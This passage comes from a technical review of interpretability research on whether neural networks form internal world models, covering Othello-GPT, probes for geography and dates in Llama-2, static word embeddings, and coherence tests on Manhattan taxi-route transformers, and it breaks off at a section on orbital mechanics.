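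Karvonen's chess result would need its own baseline, and a stronger one than an untrained network, because a simple record of where each piece last moved should reveal much of the board.

### How the network computes the board

An Othello program would keep a board and update it after every move. A transformer can't do this for a whole game. Which discs a move flips depends on their current colours, which depend on earlier flips. Once a layer has computed the board after one move, only later layers can use that board to work out the next. The network has eight layers, which is too few to update the board move by move through a game of up to 60 moves.

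It is easy to compute which squares are occupied. Nanda and colleagues found that heads in the transformer's first attention layer, which copies information between positions in the move sequence, gather the list of squares already played. After that layer, a probe could tell empty squares from full ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits the relative labels.

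Working out the colours is harder. In 2024, researchers who traced individual units in Othello-GPT found that it appears to combine many local rules. One unit in an early layer implements roughly this rule: if a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 aren't empty, shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule applies only to that part of the board, so the network needs other units for the same pattern elsewhere. The unit can also fire when the discs on B4 and C4 don't flip, a mistake that later layers correct. The encoded state of a square often moves back and forth across the early layers before it settles.

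The researchers found that the choice of moves is similarly divided among units. They counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make some move legal. For about three-quarters of these patterns, they found a unit in the later middle layers that detected, with very few mistakes, a group of patterns that included it. Their best guess was that the network uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single concise algorithm, although they couldn't rule out such an algorithm.

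Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. For each unit, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how strongly the unit responds. In one late layer, trees of at most four questions predicted 913 of the 2,048 units well ($R^2$ above 0.7). The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced these units with their trees, but its performance fell sharply when they removed the units instead.

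They also switched off only the units for one pattern, such as a particular diagonal. For squares outside the central sixteen, this cut the probability of a move there to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, and in 8% of cases where a different pattern did. The rules therefore affect the network's choices as their descriptions imply. But in most cases the drop was smaller, so other mechanisms must contribute. Singh and colleagues point to circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move, which short rules about individual squares don't describe.

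One reply to the 2024 findings is that a transformer of this size may not be able to do much better. A general procedure for flipping discs would need its own earlier results as inputs, which the architecture mostly rules out. The network would also have to apply a general pattern detector separately at every place on the board within the same pass, which may take up as much of the network as separate rules would. The reply shows that a program can be short for an ordinary computer and still have no short equivalent in a transformer, which has no loops, but it doesn't prove that a shorter solution is impossible.

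A network can represent one board state without computing it with one compact algorithm. The edits by Li and colleagues and by Nanda and colleagues support the view that the network represents one state, because changing one encoded disc alters the predictions for all the squares it should affect. The local rules suggest that no single compact algorithm computes that state. Singh and colleagues' decision trees take the board as their input, so they describe many rules that use the same state.

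A long list of rules for working out the colours of the discs strengthens the description-length argument for sharing, because repeating the relevant rules for each of the 60 possible moves would make the description much longer. But a long list also gives less reason to expect good results on unusual games, because the network has to learn each rule from examples in that rule's part of the board. The successful edits to unreachable boards don't resolve this, because they put the board directly into the activations. They tested whether the network can choose moves from a strange board, but not whether it can work out such a board from a list of moves.

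The network may not always use the full board to predict legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete, correct board, and this became more common towards the end. When few squares are empty, most of them are likely to be legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, which suggests that it uses both that representation and simpler rules.

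The network also becomes less reliable as the game goes on. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by the 58th move. This is much higher than Li and colleagues' error rate because it includes every illegal option, not just the network's top choice. A collection of approximate rules for updating the board might get worse with each move, unlike an exact procedure.

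There is less evidence that the network models how the board changes, the other sense of "world model". Nanda and colleagues could read off which discs had just flipped, and removing that signal for one disc shifted the network's predictions towards the moves that would be legal if the disc hadn't flipped. Linear probes by Cao and colleagues could distinguish legal moves from moves onto occupied squares, moves that enclose nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player, but they didn't test whether the network uses this information.

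### Several games in one network

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained single networks on two games at once to see whether they would share one board between them. They paired ordinary Othello with each of three variants:

- *NoMidFlip*, in which only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line flip;
- *DelFlank*, in which enclosed discs disappear, the starting position is different, and a player may move next to any disc of their own;
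- *Iago*, which has the same rules as Othello but a scrambled set of tokens for the squares.

For NoMidFlip and DelFlank, the researchers fitted linear probes on one game and used them to edit the board in the other. The edits worked nearly as well as those made with the game's own probes. In the NoMidFlip network, the two sets of probe directions were almost parallel in most layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. The edits also worked for DelFlank, even though its directions were less similar, at about 0.67.

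The same list of moves can produce different boards in the two games. The more often a square's contents differed between the games, the more the NoMidFlip network's encodings of that square differed between them. A small group of components in the fourth and fifth layers helped determine which game's rules the network applied. Chawla and colleagues steered these components in cases where either game was possible. They measured how much of the probability on moves legal in only one of the games went to moves legal only in ordinary Othello. Steering in one direction raised this share from 0.48 to 0.68, and steering in the other lowered it to 0.01.

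On longer move lists that were legal in both ordinary Othello and DelFlank, a probe of the DelFlank network for the ordinary board was about 99% accurate, while a probe for the DelFlank board was only 67% accurate. Ordinary Othello was the likelier game for these lists, because random DelFlank games almost never stay legal in ordinary Othello for long. Out of 20 million, only about 19 were expected to be legal in both games after ten moves. The network had apparently settled on ordinary Othello early and lost most of the DelFlank board.

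For Iago, however, the board directions had a similarity of only 0.03 to those for ordinary Othello, no more than chance. When Chawla and colleagues applied the rotation that best aligned the two sets, the similarity rose to 0.98. The baseline for comparison is 0.68, which even random sets of directions can reach because a rotation in 512 dimensions is so flexible. In a stricter test, they fitted one rotation to the activations for a set of games and applied it to new ones. When they rotated the network's activations for an ordinary Othello game at any layer but the last, the network made nearly perfect predictions for the same game in Iago's tokens.

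Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network learned the same abstract structure for both games. Their results are good evidence for a common form, but also evidence against a single shared encoding. The two sets of directions are nearly perpendicular, so the network seems to hold two copies of the same kind of board, one for each set of tokens. Translating both sets of tokens into one internal form would have let it use the same rules for both games, which should be more efficient, but training didn't produce that solution. All of these experiments used one architecture and equal amounts of data from two games, so other mixtures might give different results.

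Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024), in *mOthello*, had found a similar separation in networks trained on Othello in several artificial languages. Each game appeared in only one language, and the network had to continue it in that language. In the simplest kind of language, each move has one token. In another, a move takes one to three tokens, and in a third, it has separate tokens for its row and column. The researchers fitted a probe with a hidden layer on games in one language and tested it on games in another. They also varied the number of moves for which the two languages had the same token, which they call an *anchor*. The first language in each pair was of the simplest kind:

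| Second language | No anchors | 1 anchor | 2 anchors | 4 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token per move | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| One to three tokens per move | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Separate row and column tokens | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

Without anchors, the probe did little better than always guessing "empty", which is right for about 46% of squares. Four shared tokens were enough to align the encodings for every pair. In networks trained on 20 or more languages without anchors, the languages formed clusters. Probes transferred well within a cluster and less well between clusters, and the researchers couldn't control which languages ended up together. Training on views of the same kind of board therefore didn't produce one encoding unless something in the data connected the views.

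Even when encodings were aligned, what a network learned in one language didn't always carry over to another. Hua and colleagues first trained networks on games that all began with the same three moves, which left them room to improve at other games, and then trained them on a wider range of games in only one language. In networks with anchors, the improvement didn't extend to the other language, although a probe could read the board in both. It did extend when the network had to answer in one common set of tokens from the start, whatever the language of the game.

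## Maps and timelines inside language models

In Othello, the moves determine the board exactly. Ordinary language models learn from text, and the latent state behind that text includes where places are and when things happened. Researchers can't choose the partial views in that text the way Park chose the seven tasks, so they have to examine models that others have already trained.

### Reading a map off Llama-2

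In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for coordinates and dates in the activations of Llama-2, a family of open-weight language models with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters. They ran six sets of names through the model, recorded the activations at each name's last token, and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or the date, from those activations. They then tested the probes on other names.

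Besides $R^2$, they used an error score that takes local crowding into account. For each tested name, it measures the share of names whose predictions lay closer to the tested name's true position than its own prediction did. Guessing gives 50%. The last two columns of the table show this score for the largest model, first when the probe was trained on other names from the same region or period, and then when it was trained on none.

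| Data | Names | $R^2$, 7B | $R^2$, 70B | Error, region or period seen | Error, region or period left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 7.1% | 16.4% |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 12.1% | 18.8% |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 26.2% | 43.3% |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 10.5% | 12.2% |
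| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 18.2% | 20.0% |

Probe accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes with a hidden layer did little better than linear ones, and asking the model for the location before giving the name made little difference. Gurnee and Tegmark's explanation is that a model processes a name without access to the text that follows, so it is useful to encode information that many later questions might need.

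A high $R^2$ doesn't by itself show that the model has a map. It might have one yes-or-no feature for each country and no other geography. The probe could then use each country's latitude as the weight on that country's feature,

$$\hat{y} = \sum_c \text{lat}_c \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the place is in country } c],$$

and put every place at the centre of its country. The arrangement of the countries would come from the researchers' labels.

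Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole countries because a probe trained without any places in France can't have learned a weight for "in France". For left-out countries the error more than doubled but stayed far below 50%. The predictions tended to lie in the right direction from the centre of the data but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself encodes position, because yes-or-no features for regions larger than a country could produce the same result.

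They also tested whether cities, lakes and buildings share one encoding. Leaving one type of place out of the probe's training raised the error for places around the world from 11.3% to only 14.7%. The same test on dates for songs, films and books raised the error from 15.9% to 27.1%, although the order of the dates stayed mostly right.

Their probes had thousands of weights per coordinate, which leaves room for memorisation. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used a method with almost no fitted parameters. They took vectors from commercial embedding services and subtracted the vectors for a few examples at one end of a timeline or region from the vectors for a few at the other end. This gave them an axis, along which they ranked everything else. The ranking recovered a meaningful order in both time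 and space.

Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models learn detailed representations of space and time. They regard these representations as basic ingredients of a world model, but they don't claim to have found a model of dynamics.

### What fixed word vectors already contain

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the test on *static word embeddings*, which are much simpler than a language model. They give each word one fixed vector that summarises which other words tend to occur near it. Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, so no network processed the name and word order had no effect. On the same world places, linear probes on these averages reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama-2. For years of death, they reached 0.42 to 0.57, compared with 0.79 to 0.84 for Llama-2.

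The spelling of a place's name partly predicts its location. Garg predicted coordinates from counts of two- to four-character sequences in the names, and scored 0.61 for world places and 0.46 for US places. About a quarter of the world names include a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", which probably helps. Llama-2's scores closed 63% to 77% of the gap between these and a perfect score, so spelling alone doesn't explain its world and US results. For New York City, the spelling-based predictions scored 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37). Llama-2's scores of 0.22 and 0.36 don't clearly beat that, so they aren't evidence of a street-level map.

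Averaged word vectors have an obvious handicap, which is that they can't tell apart two places with the same name. Barenholtz therefore also used vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article its own static vector. This table compares the representations on places that have such a vector:

| Representation | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries, latitude / longitude | Median error |
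|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B (language model) | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B (language model) | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

By $R^2$, the article vectors match Pythia and close most of the gap to Llama-2. On years of death, they match Llama-2. They also have an advantage, because each vector is already matched to the right place or person, while a language model has to infer this from the name. But Pythia's median error is less than half that of the article vectors, so it locates a typical place much more precisely even though its $R^2$ is no better.

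Barenholtz argues that the language models' lead comes mostly from picking the right country or century. Guessing that each place lies at the average position of its country's places gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Knowing only the century in which a person died gives 1.00 after rounding. $R^2$ on these data therefore measures almost entirely how well a model sorts places into countries and people into centuries. Within countries, even Llama-2's predictions correlate only weakly with the true positions.

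One of Barenholtz's checks suggests that these weak correlations understate what Llama-2 encodes. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country, then fitted a new probe to the remainder. Its correlation with true position within countries was 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the ordinary probe on the same places. An ordinary probe has to fit the differences between countries first, and apparently loses local detail as a result. When Barenholtz also removed what the static vectors could predict, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, so most of this local order isn't linearly available from word averages.

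When whole continents were left out, the probes on every representation did worse than guessing the average position of the left-out places. Their median error in longitude for the Americas was more than 140 degrees.

### How distances in text become a map

Why would counts of neighbouring words contain a map at all? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a mathematical answer. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ their separate frequencies. The association between the two words is approximately

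$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j},$$

which is positive if they occur together more often than chance. Common methods for learning word vectors in effect keep the eigenvectors of $M$ with the largest eigenvalues. Each kept eigenvector, suitably scaled, becomes one component of the word vectors.

Suppose that the association between two places depends only on how far apart they are. For example, take five towns at equal intervals along a road, and let the association halve with each step, so $M_{ij} = 2^{-|i-j|}$. After we subtract the average vector, the leading component has these values for the five towns, up to scale:

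$$(1,\ 0.78,\ 0,\ -0.78,\ -1).$$

The towns are in the right order, but the two at each end are too close together. A later component oscillates faster:

$$(1,\ -1.28,\ 0,\ 1.28,\ -1).$$

Adding 1.73 times the first component to 0.27 times the second gives $(2, 1, 0, -1, -2)$, the towns' exact positions along the road. A linear probe computes this kind of weighted sum, so it can recover the positions even though neither component changes linearly along the road.

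Karkada and colleagues prove that the components are waves when the items are evenly spaced. With the association patterns they study, the slowest waves have the largest amplitudes. US states aren't evenly spaced, so they computed the components for the 48 contiguous states numerically, assuming that association depends only on distance. The leading components looked much like those of word vectors trained on Wikipedia, a text-embedding model, and the language model Gemma 2 2B. For Gemma, they had to set aside the first component, which mainly reflected whether the state's name had two tokens.

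*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026), a follow-up to Gurnee and Tegmark's work, fits this account. It searched for any smooth function of place or date that a linear probe can read, rather than only the coordinate itself. In Llama-2-7B, it found several such functions of a work's release date and similar structure for US places.

The wave account also helps explain Barenholtz's results. A few slow waves can place something in roughly the right region, but fine position depends on many fast waves with small amplitudes. In the theory, the share of variance that the best probe misses shrinks as $r^{-1/D}$, where $r$ is the number of components and $D$ the number of dimensions. On a two-dimensional map, halving that share takes four times as many components. The account also makes the failure on left-out continents less surprising, because a sum of waves that approximates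 a straight line over one part of the map need not stay straight elsewhere. A model could therefore encode position in this form and still fail the test.

The layout of places could in principle come entirely from sentences that mention two of them. Karkada and colleagues tested the same possibility for the months, whose word vectors form a circle. They built the matrix $M$ for 25,000 words from Wikipedia and set the association between every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together no more often than chance. With 1,000-component vectors, the months still formed a circle in the right order.

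The missing information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

Their explanation is a latent variable that many words share. Let $t$ be the time of year, and suppose each word $i$ has a season $t_i$ in which it is most common:

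$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\bigl(1 + g(t - t_i)\bigr),$$

where $g$ is largest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words depend on each other only through $t$, averaging over the year gives

$$P(i,j) = P(i)\,P(j)\,\bigl(1 + K(t_i - t_j)\bigr),$$

where $K$ is determined by $g$. The association between two words then depends only on the gap between their seasons. With $N$ seasonal words, the leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to $N$. Deleting the associations among 12 months changes only 144 entries of $M$, so its effect on the leading components vanishes as $N$ grows. Karkada and colleagues didn't repeat the deletion for places, but they argue that the same reasoning applies, since many words depend on location too.

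### A rival explanation or the mechanism?

Gurnee and Tegmark presented their results as evidence against the view that language models learn only "an enormous collection of superficial statistics". Static vectors are a compressed form of such statistics, so a map that can be read from them isn't evidence against that view. The contents of these vectors can also look more like a collection of heuristics than a state. Barenholtz found that the names of eastern places had vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and that those of southern places had vectors closer to "dengue". A probe can combine hundreds of such clues into a decent estimate of longitude even if no part of the system has computed one. The layout also depends on what people write about, which doesn't always match distance in space or time. In the Wikipedia vectors, the timeline of years has kinks at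 the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years.

On the other hand, the argument for a shared state starts from this kind of data. How often two towns appear together and how often "dengue" appears near either of them both depend partly on where the towns are. Each count is a noisy partial view of one latent state, and a word-vector model has to fit all of these views with a single vector per word. For 25,000 words there are about 312 million pairs, but vectors with 1,000 components hold only 25 million numbers, so they can't store every association separately. The shared latent variable accounts for much of what they retain. The experiment with the months comes close to testing this directly. With the month pairs blanked out, a table of word pairs doesn't show which month follows January, but a representation built from many views of the calendar still does.

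The second reading seems right about where the map comes from. Karkada and colleagues describe a mechanism by which many partial views produce an encoding of the latent state, and it is closely related to the geometric memory that Noroozizadeh and colleagues found in graph networks. But this account supports less of the argument than a map inside Llama-2 first seemed to. A word-vector model is designed to reuse one vector for every prediction about a word, so it can't show that training would produce a shared encoding rather than several separate ones. The model also has no later layers that could use the coordinates.

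Barenholtz claims only that successful decoding can't distinguish a model of the world from word associations, and explicitly leaves open whether language models have such a model. Williams (2025) makes a similar point from the philosophy of mind in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, arguing that matching structures are everywhere, so a match between activations and geography isn't enough to make the activations a representation of geography. The system also has to exploit the match in a way that explains its success at some task. Otherwise the activations might match the structure of the text, which happens to match the world.

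### Do the models use it?

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual units whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. One such unit in Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They set its activation to different values while the model completed sentences saying that a work was written in "19…". This could change the predicted decade for all three works they tried, a song, a film and a book.

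They also switched off units that responded to location. The predictions that worsened most included the word "Europe" after a description of Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in the region, and the climate class of tropical towns. These examples come from the ten worst cases for each unit, so they show what the unit contributes to but not how much the model relies on it overall.

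Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited location more directly in two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They adjusted the activations for a city's name so that a probe's predicted coordinates moved closer to the true ones or further away. The models became better at predicting the city's country when the coordinates moved closer and worse when they moved away. The improvement is more informative, since almost any damage to the activations could lower accuracy. But location and country are so closely linked that the edits may have strengthened a country feature rather than a position on a map. Distances between countries in the activations also correlated only weakly with real distances, with an average rank correlation of about 0.2.

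*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports mixed results for descriptions of small scenes rather than geography. Adding the direction for "above" or "below" to the activations changed the model's answer about where an object was in all 100 cases for each, but the direction for "behind" worked in only 5 of 100. The researchers added these directions at the last token, just before the answer, so some of the successes could come from making the word "above" more likely without moving the object in any internal scene.

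None of these studies changed a city's encoded position and checked whether the model's answers about its distances, neighbours and climate all changed to match. That test would best distinguish a shared map from separately stored facts.

### Naming a city from its distances

Fine-tuning a model on a single view, as in Park's test with Atlantis, is another way to look for a shared representation. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, did this with commercial language models. They replaced the names of five well-known cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) with codes such as "City 50337", then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to give the distance and compass direction between each coded city and other cities at least 2,000 km away, using about 5,000 examples per coded city. No example included the coded city's real name, and no single example was enough to identify it.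 They also added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to exact figures it had memorised.

The fine-tuned models could often name the city. GPT-3.5 did so 56% of the time across ten runs. It also gave the correct local food an average probability of 57% when the other options came from neighbouring countries. Answering the food question requires the model to combine the city's identity with facts unrelated to distance.

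The models must have linked the code to the city during fine-tuning rather than when they were asked the question. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when it was instead given up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt and had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

The distances were only roughly right. For far-away cities that weren't in the training examples, GPT-3.5's average error was 283 km. It did worse for cities less than 2,000 km away, possibly because it never had to produce such short distances during fine-tuning. GPT-4's average error for far-away cities was about 180 km, and it was also better at the questions about identity. Treutlein and colleagues stress that this ability was unreliable across their wider set of tasks, especially when the hidden facts were more complex.

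In Park's experiment, fine-tuning on distances alone didn't help with other questions about the new cities. The results may differ because GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris, so it only had to connect an unfamiliar code to that knowledge rather than add a new point to its map.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found evidence for this in the open-weight model Gemma 3 12B. They froze the model and trained a single vector, which they added to one layer's activations at the tokens of the city's code name. On the test questions, this worked at least as well as the usual fine-tuning method, which makes small adjustments to the weights. They suggest that the model already has a representation of the city that it uses for many tasks, and that training finds a vector pointing towards it.

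Their results are more complicated than that hypothesis suggests. Applying the usual method to every layer fitted the task, but the model then answered almost no questions about the city's identity correctly. Adjusting a single middle layer let it answer some. Adding the difference between the activations for the real name and those for the code also worked in early layers, but training usually found very different vectors. In a related task, where the codes stood for arithmetic functions, the vectors also differed between repeated runs. Several different edits can therefore lead the model to the same answers, and it isn't clear that they all work in the same way.

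If adding one vector lets the model answer questions about distance, name and food, those answers probably draw on a shared representation. That representation could be a position on a map, or it could be an entry for Tokyo that stores its location as one fact among many. Testing a vector for an unnamed point in the ocean would distinguish the two, because the model would have no existing entry to connect it to.

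## Networks that predict well without one coherent state

Some networks predict their training data almost perfectly but still give answers that no single underlying state could explain. They are the strongest evidence against the argument, because they are trained on plentiful data from simple environments, which should favour a shared state.

### Testing for coherence

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, proposed two tests for environments in which the current state determines which moves are legal and where each one leads. Both tests compare the *continuations* (sequences of further moves) that a network permits after two *histories* (sequences of moves so far). A network permits a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above some threshold, which was 1% in the main experiments. The *compression* test checks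 whether the network permits the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The *distinction* test checks whether, when two histories lead to different states, the network permits continuations after one that it rules out after the other.

Checking only the next move isn't enough to establish that a network has a coherent map. Suppose a city has 100 rows of 100 intersections, with a two-way street between each pair of neighbours. A network without any map assigns north, south, east and west a probability of 1/4 each, regardless of the previous moves. All four moves are legal at the 9,604 intersections away from the city's edge. Averaged over all 10,000 intersections, 99% of the network's moves are legal, even though they imply a map with no boundary.

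This network passes the compression test because it treats all histories alike, but it fails the distinction test. It permits "east, east, east" both in the city centre, where the sequence is legal, and two blocks from the eastern edge, where it is illegal.

A network can also make the opposite mistake and treat one location as two. Suppose "east, north" and "north, east" lead to the same corner, but the network permits a further "east" only after the first route. No map fits this, because a corner's exits don't depend on how the driver got there. Yet the network's most probable next move might be "north" after both routes, which is legal.

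### Directions for Manhattan taxis

Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and the compass directions for a route between them. They trained transformers on three kinds of route: the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, the shortest routes under simulated traffic, and random walks.

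On new pairs of places from the same data, all three networks produced valid routes at least 96% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route in 97% of cases. To test how well the networks recovered from detours, the researchers sometimes replaced a network's chosen move with a random legal one:

| Training routes | Next move legal | Compression | Distinction, precision / recall | Valid routes, 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
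|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

Recall is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the network also treats as distinguishing. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are correct. A pair of histories fails the compression test if even one of 30 sampled continuations is permitted after one history but not the other.

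The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map included streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. To check whether occasional random errors could produce such a map, they added errors at the same rate to routes from the true map. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

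Random walks probably worked better because they eventually use every street in many combinations, while shortest routes never show what happens after a wrong turn. The random walks also contained about 39 times as much text as the shortest routes, and the network trained on them was larger. But the network trained on traffic data was as large as the random-walk network and had about 14 times as much text as the shortest-route network, yet it did no better than the shortest-route network. The kind of route therefore seems to matter more than the amount of data.

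The tests also penalise some behaviour that is correct for the training task. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would assign almost no probability to a legal street that leads the wrong way, so it would allow few of the continuations that the recall score counts. Under simulated traffic, the route so far gives information about which streets are congested, so a perfect predictor might continue differently from the same corner depending on the route taken to reach it. The detour results are better evidence of a poor map, because a driver with a good map could recover from a single wrong turn.

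The same tests gave different results for the two Othello networks that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. With 10% random detours, the random-game network still completed 97% of games legally, while the championship network completed only 5%. Here too, part of the low compression score may be legitimate, because the history of a human game contains information about the players' skill, but that doesn't explain the illegal moves after detours.

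### The map inside the random-walk network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map in the activations of the random-walk network, from which they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the network used these encodings, they picked two intersections that were each one move from the same destination but needed different moves to reach it. When they replaced the encoding of the taxi's true position with the other intersection's encoding, the network chose the right move for the new position in 93% of 200 cases. With a random intersection's encoding, it did so in 8%.

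They also tested for a world model in the dynamics sense, which the Othello experiments hardly did. They gave the network a move after adding an intersection's encoding to its activations, and measured which intersection's encoding grew most. This was the correct next intersection for 77% of streets.

The network makes illegal moves despite its good map because the directions that encode the 4,516 intersections overlap. They lie mostly within 244 of the 1,600 available dimensions, so activating one partly activates others. The correct direction usually has by far the strongest signal, but that signal weakens when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. This was true of 0.1% of positions in routes like those in training, compared with 5.4% in routes between the more distant pairs used to draw the map. Those positions in the longer-distance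 routes accounted for 57% of the routes that ended in an illegal move.

The low compression score has a similar explanation. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of histories and could read the correct shared intersection from the activations after both histories in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The network encoded the right position at the end of each history, and its errors came later, during the long continuations. When they strengthened the encoding of the correct position after every move, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, which supports their explanation, although the score was still well short of 1.

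The networks trained on shortest routes had much worse maps. The same method reliably identified only 13% of intersections in the network trained on plain shortest routes and 17% in the one trained with traffic. Both networks did encode the direction of the destination, which helps with choosing a route but gives no information about which streets exist.

Changing the training objective can also improve the map. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict their own next activations as well as the next token (*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*). Let $h_t$ be the final-layer activations at step $t$. If $h_t$ gives the correct probabilities for the next token, and $h_t$ together with that token determines $h_{t+1}$, then $h_t$ is enough to predict the rest of the sequence, one step at a time. Ordinary next-token training doesn't guarantee this.

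Beckmann and colleagues trained two networks of the same size on random walks, one of them with an extra objective. With that objective, the accuracy of a probe for where each street leads rose from 82% to 95%, but the compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.56. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training on several future tokens at once also improves compression and recovery from detours.

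### What a network learns from a few examples

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different test, called an *inductive bias probe*, which looks at how a trained network learns something new. On the three-by-three grid, a researcher would give each cell a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune a copy of the network on the labels for a small set of move lists, and then have it label other lists. The researcher would repeat this many times with new labels.

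If the network generalises according to the cell, two lists that end in the same cell should always get the same label. Lists that end in different cells should often get different ones. For a network fine-tuned on dataset $D$, let $m_D(x)$ be its label for input $x$, and let $\phi(x)$ be the true state. The two scores are

$$R = P\bigl(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\bigr), \qquad D_{\text{diff}} = 1 - P\bigl(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \ne \phi(x')\bigr),$$

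rescaled so that 0 means no information about the state and 1 is perfect.

They applied the probe to Othello and to a simple track with five positions, on which each move goes left, goes right or stays put. The pretrained networks' preferred moves were legal at least 99% of the time in both environments, but their scores were much lower:

| Network | Track, same state | Track, different states | Othello, same state | Othello, different states |
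|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The transformer did worse on the track than all the recurrent and related networks tested, which have to carry forward a summary of the past. On Othello, learning to predict moves didn't improve the transformer's scores.

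Yet the pretrained transformer was much better at learning to answer ordinary questions about the board. After fine-tuning, it could tell which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the untrained one. Random labels may be an unusually hard test, because after only 100 examples a network that encodes each square will tend to give similar boards similar labels. This lowers its different-state score even if it encodes the board perfectly.

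In both environments, all five types of network were worse at distinguishing states that had the same legal next moves. The Othello transformer, for example, had a different-state score of 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for other pairs. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks generalise according to which moves are legal next, a coarser state than the board.

The networks probably don't merge those boards completely, since that would be hard to reconcile with the successful edits to individual discs. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi network, where intersections with the same exits had similar encodings but the network could still distinguish them. The grouping also helped, because when the network confused two such intersections, its next move was usually still legal.

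### Orbits and the law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, which in Newton's theory is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

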